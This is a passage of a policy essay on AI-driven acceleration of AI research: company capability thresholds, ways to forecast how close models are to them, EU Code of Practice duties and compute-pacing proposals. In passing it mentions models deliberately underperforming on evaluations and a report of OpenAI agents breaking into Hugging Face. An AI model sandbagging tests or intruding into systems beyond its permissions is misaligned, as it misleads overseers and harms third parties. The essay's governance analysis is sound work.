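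Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, this requires labour to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests that the labour speed-up may now be about tenfold, because the easier ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

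Those numbers hold only if labour and experiments matter equally. If α is 0.67 instead of one half, and λ is 1, labour would have to speed up only about three to five times for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Under either assumption, limited experimental compute is already holding progress back, since labour has sped up by much more than overall capability.

It is harder to say whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026) both note that a naive extrapolation leads, within about a year, to what Cotra describes as superintelligence and Mowshowitz as full recursive self-improvement. Such an extrapolation assumes that each gain will bring the next one sooner. We can't infer this from one year at roughly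 double the old pace, because feedback too weak to sustain itself could produce the same doubling.

The self-sustaining case in the derivation assumes AI does all the research labour, not just software engineering. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the point at which companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Cotra thinks METR's report, taken at face value, points to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz writes that it led many people to bring their forecasts forward. Forecasts that changed because of the report do not independently support its findings.

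### Company thresholds and a common proposal

The three main companies all set their thresholds for automated AI research by the speed of progress. Anterola and colleagues compare the versions below.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | A doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research | The rate expected without much help from AI |
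| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Substantially faster progress after using a model to speed up AI development | Historical rates |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

Google DeepMind gives no number, so it would be hard for an outsider to show that a model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic's April wording required a comparison with how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody could observe. According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy instead uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, which is easier to measure. Both versions let Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

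Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies, under which a model crosses the threshold if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the usual pace brings 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double the usual pace also brings 12 months of extra progress, so OpenAI's threshold matches Anthropic's in extra progress if "several months" means three. But producing that extra progress in the shorter time takes more advanced AI, so Anterola and colleagues regard OpenAI's version as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept.

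Their test divides a company's recent rate of improvement by its earlier trend. If C is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and t its release date, the recent rate is

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old),

where the two models must be at least three months apart. A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, the slope of the trend over a fixed earlier period. The period has to be fixed because a baseline that included recent models would rise as progress accelerated, and might hide the acceleration.

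For Anthropic, Anterola and colleagues compared Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026, with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. The score rose at a rate of about 43.6 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year implied by two earlier Claude models. Measuring from Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, would raise the ratio to 3.3, still well short of five.

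The proposed rule can miss a large acceleration if the acceleration is steady enough. A company that progressed at twice the old pace for two years would make two extra years of progress, double the rule's threshold, but would never trigger the rule. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate over about a year, already implies almost enough extra progress to meet the threshold. A rule could avoid this gap by also counting the extra progress a company has accumulated since a fixed date.

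The threshold concerns acceleration due to AI, but the test measures acceleration from any cause, including more computing power or staff. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether those inputs have grown unusually fast, and whether models are improving quickly on tests of AI research. They add that it might be right to strengthen safeguards whatever the cause, since faster progress makes the other risks arrive sooner.

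### Confirmation after the acceleration has begun

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is backward-looking. A new model's score reflects research that people and older models did before the new one existed. The new model's own contribution appears only in its successors' scores, and by then those successors may be speeding up research even more.

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its pace of progress rises to two, four and then eight times the usual rate in successive quarters. Under the proposed rule, a crossing would be confirmed only at the end of the third quarter. By then the company would have made three and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in nine months. Under a rule that required only a doubling, the crossing would have been confirmed six months earlier, after half a year's worth.

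Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, but outsiders often know only its release date. A company could lengthen the delay by holding back a release, which would keep its measured rate below the threshold while its researchers continued to use the model. Limits on which models companies may use for AI research would address this more directly.

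Anthropic's lower threshold has already shown how confirmation can lag. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. A private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but included a true figure above two as a plausible possibility. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

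In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

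If the July models did cross the factor-of-two threshold, nearly four months passed before an outside evaluator could say publicly that this was even plausible. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made almost eight months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The delay was this long even though METR had far better access than most outsiders. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so two careful analysts could still disagree about whether the company had reached a factor of two.

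## Judging in advance how near a threshold is

To prepare safeguards before its models reach a threshold, a company needs an estimate of threshold proximity, which is how much more effective compute or time separates its present models from the threshold. A review that comes four months late can't help it prepare in advance. AI companies have tried several ways of estimating threshold proximity since 2023 and have abandoned some of them.

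### Testing after every fixed increase in compute

The simplest method is to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities each time effective compute has grown by a fixed multiple. Evaluators need a way to measure effective compute, and they get a series of scores at known intervals of it. A model can then cross a threshold unnoticed only between rounds.

The leading companies chose different compute multiples as triggers for testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Anthropic used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling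 Policy* (2026). All three later tied testing to releases or the calendar instead.

| Company | Early interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute (December 2023) | Tests before significant deployments, and during development if forecasts justify them (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 4 times, or six months of later improvements (October 2024) | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models (July 2026) |
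| Google DeepMind | 6 times, and every three months of fine-tuning (May 2024) | An assessment before a new model's first external release, and checks on later versions (April 2026) |

The time it takes to cross a compute interval depends on how fast effective compute grows. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute doubles in about five months, quadruples in ten and grows sixfold in 13. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows by about 1.24 orders of magnitude a year, and those times fall to about three, six and seven and a half months.

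The main advantage of a compute interval over a calendar is that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. In the earlier example of a fivefold speed-up in algorithms, effective compute grows by 2.9 OOMs a year, so a sixfold increase would take about three months. A company that reported every six months would let effective compute grow 28-fold between reports. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

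Testing at compute intervals misses improvements that need little compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, which lets the company release better models more often. Frequent tests also take up staff time. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

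The interval between tests can also be too wide even if a company never misses one. On the steeper of the two invented risk curves, a fourfold increase from 4 to 16 times today's compute raises the risk from 17% to 69%. A company could find a moderate problem in one round of tests and a severe one in the next.

### Setting the alarm below the threshold

Because a model can cross a threshold between tests, companies have tried to design tests that give warning before a model reaches it. In 2024, Google said it would use early warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold.

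Since the margin was as large as the interval between tests, a warning should always have come before a model crossed the threshold, but it might have left no time to act. Suppose a model needs 6.1 times its current effective compute to reach the threshold, and so narrowly misses setting off the warning. The next tests come after a sixfold increase, when the model's effective compute is less than 2% short of the threshold. If safeguards were not ready by then, Google planned to pause further deployment or development, or to add other measures such as more precise tests.

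An early Anthropic policy also called for a sixfold margin. With tests after every fourfold increase in compute, the remaining margin in the worst case is a factor of 1.5, or about three months of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Deciding where to set the alarm is harder. To design a test that a model passes when it is still a sixfold increase in compute away from the threshold, evaluators have to know how ability rises with compute near that threshold, which is what they are trying to find out. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature for it to predict how large a margin it needed. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, along with informal estimates of how more compute and research would change the results.

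Google still sets alarms below its thresholds. Under its April 2026 framework, it may test more often or move an alarm if progress is too fast for the margin between them. It may also move an alarm that has already gone off, if it judges that the model is still far from the threshold and the risks remain acceptable. This makes sense when a test proves too easy. But if Google did it repeatedly, each new alarm could be closer to the threshold than the last, eventually leaving little margin.

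An intermediate threshold can also serve as an alarm, without anyone having to estimate a multiple of compute. Google's April framework added lower thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe. Anthropic moved in the other direction on automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. The February 2026 version kept only a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By July, Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

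### The zone of ambiguity

All these alarms depend on tests that can distinguish a model near the threshold from one far below it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that its quick biology tests could no longer do so. Its models passed most of them, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

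Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed it, and that a model above the threshold would pass their test 99% of the time. If models below the threshold pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 68%. If the test is easier and they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 32%. A failure would still be strong evidence that the model is below the threshold, but modern models rarely fail easy tests.

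Long trials could settle how near a model is to a threshold, but their results arrive late. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that policymakers who waited for a full trial of each model would be regulating outdated threats. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute grows about threefold during an eight-month trial.

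The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If an older model gave people dangerous help, a newer one without extra safeguards probably can too, but a newer model might give such help even if the older one did not.

OpenAI combines both kinds of evidence. Before every release that the framework covers, it runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, can then check whether the automated tests were right. This works well while most models score below the preset level, but once every new model scores above it, the automated tests no longer show which models need a deep dive.

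Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Such precautions help protect the public from the company's own models, but Anthropic concluded that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other developers and governments to act.

Ambiguity about whether a threshold has been reached can also let a company's self-interest influence its judgment. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer it to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept.

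### Extending the trend in test scores

Evaluators can estimate how near a threshold is by extrapolation, without waiting for a trial. They plot the scores of successive models against effective compute or release date, extend the line, and read off the compute or date at which it reaches the score they associate with the threshold.

In 2023, OpenAI gave a fictional example of how a company might use such a projection. Staff discover a much better prompting technique, update their scaling estimates, and project that cyber risk will become "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. The company treats this forecast as it would a test result and stops training the model until it has safeguards to reduce the risk.

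A projection depends heavily on which score evaluators extend. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, a straight line through the average scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reaches 32 towards the end of 2026. But an average of 32 requires every run to succeed, so the first completed run can come earlier, as it did in April with Mythos Preview. Evaluators could not have extended the completion rate instead, because it was zero for both earlier models. Forecasting the first completed attack would have required predicting both the average score and how much scores would vary between runs.

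Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to extrapolate the results of trials with people. Researchers would fit a regression to models that have already been through an uplift trial:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ.

Here U is the uplift, each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β measures how much uplift changes with that score. The fitted equation predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores alone. Researchers would run further trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a preset level.

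Predicting trial results from benchmark scores could save months, but there are few trials to fit an equation to. A regression on five benchmarks needs well over five comparable trials. Anthropic's trials of experts writing virology protocols cover five models, and the time limits differed. An equation that adds up scores also can't represent a practical barrier that makes extra knowledge almost useless until someone overcomes it. And once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish them, its scores no longer help predict anything.

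### Finding abilities before they appear

Two models that both score zero on a task may differ greatly in how close they are to succeeding. When it published its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) pointed to its team's paper on assessing how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

Evaluators can fine-tune weaker models on examples of the task. If a fine-tuned model succeeds where the original fails, the original was probably close to the threshold. By repeating this at several model sizes, evaluators can find how much training compute a fine-tuned model needs and estimate when ordinary models will succeed. Suppose that on harmless tasks, fine-tuned models succeed with a quarter of the compute that ordinary models need (an invented figure). If fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a dangerous task at 10^26 FLOP, ordinary models should follow at about 4 × 10^26. If training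 compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, evaluators would have about ten months' warning.

The weak assumption is that the same factor applies to the dangerous task. Heim and Koessler cite a five- to twentyfold range for improvements after the main training run. If the benefit of fine-tuning varied across that range between tasks, the warning time could range from one year to almost two. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something it would not otherwise have learned soon, which would make the threshold look nearer than it is. Fine-tuning on a dangerous task also requires someone to collect dangerous examples.

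If attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, as they can once a developer publishes its weights, a success after fine-tuning shows an ability already within their reach rather than forecasting a future one. For this reason, OpenAI planned in 2023 to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Google treated a model as already having any ability that foreseeable fine-tuning would bring out.

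Rare successes are another warning that a threshold may be near, but evaluators can easily miss them in a small number of runs. The weakest model in the 32-step illustration, which fails at 20% of steps, completes about 0.08% of its runs, so ten runs would almost certainly include no successes. Even at a completion rate of 3.4%, there would be a 70% chance of seeing none in ten runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at 0.08%, evaluators would need about 3,800 runs. A long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, and at that price the runs would cost more than $320,000.

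Dividing the task into stages takes far fewer attempts. If evaluators split it into four stages of eight steps, the same model completes each stage about 17% of the time. Fifty attempts at each stage are enough to estimate these rates, and multiplying the four rates gives the chance of completing the whole task, usually to within about a factor of two. By repeating this for several successive models, evaluators can track a rising completion rate while it is still too low to measure directly.

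The estimate can go wrong if the stages aren't independent. Evaluators have to start the model on each stage with the earlier work done correctly, whereas a model working alone might reach that stage with mistakes it hasn't noticed. A very hard stage also makes the estimate imprecise. If a model fails all 50 attempts at it, its true success rate could still be anything up to about 6%. And if a model deliberately underperforms, every estimate will be too low.

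### Early signals inside a model

A model's internal workings may change before its behaviour does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether such a change can predict when a simple ability will appear. The ability was induction, or continuing a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B after the next A. Induction tends to appear suddenly during training. Before it does, one of the model's attention heads usually starts to attend to the token immediately before the current one, and induction builds on this.

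Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, differing only in their random starting values. Induction followed the early signal by a median of 975 training steps, about 15% of the time the ability took to arrive. The signal also predicted almost perfectly which models would learn induction earlier. The models' loss predicted the order equally well, but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it detected the change only as it was happening.

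The gap did not stay at 975 steps when Howe changed how the models learned. Halving either the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model) or the batch size (how much text it processes per step) more than doubled it. The ratio between the signal's arrival time and induction's was more stable. Across 80 runs, the signal appeared at a median of 84% of the time induction took to appear. Howe then predicted that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the signal's training time, and tested this on five new models with a learning rate that none of the earlier ones had used. All five fell within the range.

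Forecasts also need controls, because a signal that appears in every model would predict nothing. Howe trained 33 control models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no useful repetition or because they had only one layer. In one artificial language, the early signal was useful for another purpose and gave a false alarm in all ten controls. Combining it with early traces of induction in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. With the right signal for each language, Howe found no false alarms in the 33 controls.

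These results are impressive, and the study was careful but small. Finding no false alarms in 33 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and five correct forecasts out of five are compatible with a rule that works only 55% of the time.

Howe also examined public models with up to about a billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. The early signal appeared before the ability in all three families. But Howe couldn't use these models to test whether the signal predicts when an individual run gains the ability, because their developers published only one run for each configuration.

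Howe lists use on frontier models as not established. Evaluators would need to know which internal change comes before a dangerous ability, and for most such abilities nobody knows this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. Frontier developers also train each large model once, without copies that have the ability blocked, so they could not measure the rate of false alarms. A change in training methods might also alter the ratio, and Howe has no confirmed explanation for its value of about 84%.

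Even if the ratio carried over, the warning would come within a single training run. Suppose a frontier run lasts 100 days and the signal appears on day 60. Under the rule, the ability would appear between day 67 and day 82. One to three weeks is enough time to stop the run or schedule careful tests, but far too little to build new safeguards.

### Asking experts for dates

Experts can estimate a date or a probability from whatever they know about the models and the task, including evidence that no formula uses. They can also forecast abilities for which there is no good test. But they can be badly wrong about what models can already do. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when a model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. They typically predicted a date after 2030, but a model had already matched such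 a team.

If effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a five-year forecasting error corresponds to 3.5 OOMs, which is several times larger than any safety margin the companies proposed. The error came largely from not knowing what existing models could do. Forecasters who see the latest test results before they answer should avoid that mistake, though they may still misjudge how quickly the next models will improve.

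Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures lag. This happened with the virology forecast and with AISI's estimates of progress at cyber tasks, which new models exceeded even after an upward revision. Two examples from fast-moving fields don't prove that experts always underestimate the pace. But underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a company that expects a threshold too late may have no safeguards when it arrives, rather than having built them too soon.

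### Forecasting duties in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice turns several of these methods into commitments. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to set trigger points in advance for retesting a model. These can be based on time, training compute, development stage, the number or kind of users with access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. The tests can be light and automated. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment, which companies must in any case carry out before they put a model on the market.

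A company can therefore cover several kinds of progress at once, including improvements that a training-compute interval would miss. But it chooses and justifies its own trigger points, and the Code sets no minimum frequency.

For each risk, signatories generally divide capability into measurable tiers, at least one of which their models have not yet reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and use best efforts to gather information from models already on the market to improve the estimate.

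Under the Code, companies deciding whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that missed some of its abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers get around. They must also take appropriate measures if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The Code doesn't define "soon" or specify the size of the margin, so two companies with the same forecast could act at very different times.

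Forecasts improve when someone checks them against events. The EU's AI Office could do this, since it receives each company's full framework within five business days of its confirmation. The experts who led the chapter's drafting worried that the office would lack the capacity. They wrote that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

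Companies may cover their legal duties and their own risk policies in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act and depends on legal compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

A forecast is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose evaluators combine the best available methods and conclude that a threshold is 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and that the company needs six months to test its models thoroughly and then six months to build safeguards.

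By the end of that year, effective compute has grown by 0.7 OOMs, more than the near end of the range. If the threshold was 0.5 OOMs away, models crossed it after about eight and a half months, when the safeguards were less than half built. If it was 1.5 OOMs away, the company finished the safeguards almost 14 months before models would reach it. If every distance in the range is equally likely, there is a 20% chance that the safeguards come too late.

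The outcome is very sensitive to the pace of progress. The table keeps the same range and the same year of work.

| Growth in effective compute | Near end reached | Far end reached | Chance that safeguards come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 OOMs a year | 8.6 months | 26 months | 20% |
| 1.24 OOMs a year | 4.8 months | 14.5 months | 74% |
| 2.9 OOMs a year | 2.1 months | 6.2 months | 100% |

The first row is close to the pace if a rule limited growth in physical compute to 0.2 OOMs a year and algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year. The second assumes no limit on compute, and the third assumes the limit plus a fivefold speed-up in algorithms. In the third case, the testing alone takes almost as long as reaching the far end of the range.

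The same reasoning shows how far below a threshold an alarm should sit. If s is the interval between tests in OOMs, g the yearly growth in effective compute, and T the time in years needed for further testing and for building safeguards, the margin has to be at least

s + g × T.

If models are tested after every fourfold increase in compute (0.6 orders of magnitude), compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the work needed before the threshold takes a year, the warning would have to come 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a twentyfold increase, before the threshold. The sixfold margins in the early policies were less than 0.8 orders of magnitude, so they could work only if the companies were willing to pause.

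A company can save time by starting on safeguards before the tests are finished. OpenAI intends to do this whenever a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. In the example, testing and building in parallel would take six months and use 0.35 OOMs, which leaves two and a half months to spare even if the threshold is at the near end of the range. At 1.24 OOMs a year, the same work would finish about a month too late. Starting early also means the company may work for six months on safeguards it doesn't yet need, or build the wrong ones because it doesn't know what the model can do.

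## How a growth allowance could tighten near a threshold

If risk climbs steeply around a capability threshold, a growth allowance could shrink as models approach it, leaving more time for tests and safeguards. The simplest such rule limits the risk added each year instead of the yearly multiple of compute.

### Spreading the added risk evenly

Let g be the growth in training compute, in OOMs a year, so that the risk added per year is R′(x) × g. A government that will accept at most r of added risk a year must keep

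g ≤ r / R′(x).

Where the curve is twice as steep, the allowance has to be half as large. If the curve is a straight line, the allowance is constant, like Nardo's.

On the steeper of the two invented risk curves, the slope is 4 × R × (1 − R), which is 0.07 at today's compute and 1 at the threshold, ten times today's compute. A constant allowance of 0.2 OOMs a year takes ten years to reach 100 times today's compute, and risk rises from 1.8% to 98.2% in that time. To spread this rise evenly over the same ten years, r has to be about 9.6 points a year.

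| Year | Compute under a constant allowance (today = 1) | Risk added (invented) | Compute under the even-risk rule | Risk added (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 points | 3.1 | 9.6 points |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.4 points | 4.7 | 9.6 points |
| 3 | 4.0 | 8.5 points | 6.3 | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 6.3 | 14.2 points | 8.0 | 9.6 points |
| 5 | 10 | 19.0 points | 10 | 9.6 points |
| 6 | 16 | 19.0 points | 13 | 9.6 points |
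| 7 | 25 | 14.2 points | 16 | 9.6 points |
| 8 | 40 | 8.5 points | 21 | 9.6 points |
| 9 | 63 | 4.4 points | 32 | 9.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.1 points | 100 | 9.6 points |

The even-risk rule halves the risk added in the year around the threshold, but the compute growth it allows falls sharply, from 1.36 orders of magnitude a year at the start (about twice the current rate) to under 0.1 at the threshold (about 25% a year).

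The even-risk rule's fast start is a serious defect. After one year, risk is 11% under the even-risk rule and 4% under the constant allowance. Over the first five years, it averages 26% and 17%, respectively. The even-risk rule also lets growth speed up again after the threshold, when the level of risk is highest. If the threshold were at about three times today's compute instead of ten, the first year would add 37 percentage points of risk under the even-risk rule and 11 under the constant allowance.

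A government could avoid the fast start by allowing the smaller of 0.2 OOMs a year and r/R′(x). Compute would grow by 0.2 OOMs a year for about 2.7 years, then more slowly as the curve steepened, and would reach the threshold after six and a half years instead of five. Getting to 100 times today's compute would take about 13 years, and no year would add more than 9.6 points.

On the gentler invented curve, the even-risk rule permits growth of 0.235 OOMs a year at the start and 0.185 at the threshold. A constant limit of 0.2 would therefore do almost as well and be much easier to administer.

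### What people do with the extra time

Slower growth by itself only postpones the risk. When compute reaches 100 times today's level, the risk is 98% whether that took 10 years or 13, unless safeguards, defences or scientific understanding have improved in the meantime.

To include this, let q be the share of the risk that safeguards leave in place, so that the remaining risk is q × R(x). Suppose q starts at 1 and shrinks at a steady proportional rate σ. The remaining risk then changes each year by

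q × (R′(x) × g − σ × R(x)).

Growth in compute adds the first part and better safeguards subtract the second. Keeping the total below r requires

g ≤ (r/q + σ × R(x)) / R′(x).

Suppose safeguards remove a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The permitted growth at the threshold then rises from under 0.1 OOMs a year to 0.15. If safeguards had already halved the risk by that point, the permitted growth would be 0.25 OOMs a year, more than Nardo's constant allowance.

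Slowing compute growth now lowers the risk that remains at the threshold. At 0.2 OOMs a year, compute takes five years to reach the threshold, and the remaining risk is 30%. At the current rate of 0.7, it takes 17 months, and the remaining risk is 43%. Without the improving safeguards, the remaining risk would be 50% in both cases.

This justifies growing more slowly, but it doesn't justify slowing down more near the threshold. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk every year, regardless of which models exist, both ten-year schedules in the table end with 34% of the risk remaining. The even-risk schedule does better only if safety work removes a larger share of the remaining risk in a year near the threshold than in a year far below it. That schedule spends almost four years within 0.2 OOMs of the threshold, while the constant schedule spends two. If safety work removed 20% of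 the remaining risk in each of those years and 5% in each of the others, the even-risk schedule would end with 30% remaining and the constant one with 42%.

Time may be more useful near the threshold than earlier. The AI Futures Project argues that more capable models can do more of the work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on governance. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the project's plan for an international slowdown, adds that safety research may not carry over from one generation of models to the next. For example, a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have produced research that was mostly useless for transformers. Time also lets developers accept a "safety tax", the extra compute that a safer method needs.

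In the same post, the author guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with ten years of uniform compute caps and no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. On these numbers, the uniform caps add 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and using the ten years well adds another 45. But these are the guesses of one person who helped write the plan, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its authors, is less hopeful. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%.

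Safeguards might also improve mainly because models do. If all safety progress came from better models, q would depend only on compute, and slowing growth wouldn't help. A slowdown therefore helps most when safety researchers can make progress with the models they already have.

### Triggers, schedules and conditions

A government could approximate the formula with a single trigger. Suppose the allowance drops from 0.2 to 0.1 OOMs a year when compute reaches four times today's level, and returns to 0.2 at 25 times. On the invented curve, no year adds more than 10 points, and reaching 100 times today's compute takes 14 years. This simple rule does almost as well as the formula if the cut comes early enough. If tests trigger the cut only at the threshold, the year before it will already have added 19 points.

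Some proposals would stop growth altogether at the trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but the wording leaves open how dangerous is sufficient, and companies and regulators are most likely to disagree about that.

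A schedule fixed in advance avoids arguments over test results, and regulators can start with a loose one and tighten it later. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes how the EU did this with its carbon market. Regulators first issued too many permits, and prices crashed. They then tightened the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%. But unlike a carbon cap, which limits the emissions that cause the damage, a compute schedule limits only a proxy for risk. Regulators would therefore have to guess, years ahead, the level of compute at which risk starts to rise faster.

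Growth could instead depend on safeguards. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked companies to agree on a framework for pacing development together until progress on safety demonstrably overtakes the race for capability. Such a condition ties g to q in the formula, so companies can't earn more growth just by waiting. Measuring q is difficult. A company can count its safety researchers or the attacks its filters block, but neither number gives the share of risk that remains.

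The most direct design is a ceiling on the risk itself, as in some other industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They consider such limits the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but find estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this use. A strict ceiling might also encourage companies to produce low estimates. The paper recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

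### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, whom Willison later numbered at 1,324, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

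The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and it named no growth rate, compute limit or trigger. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from outside the companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but thought the statement understated the danger.

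Pachocki has since gone further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The statement contains no rule for how fast development should go, and Pachocki has not proposed one so far.

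### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project published its proposals for domestic regulation a week after the statement. They start with a temporary pause, which regulators could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

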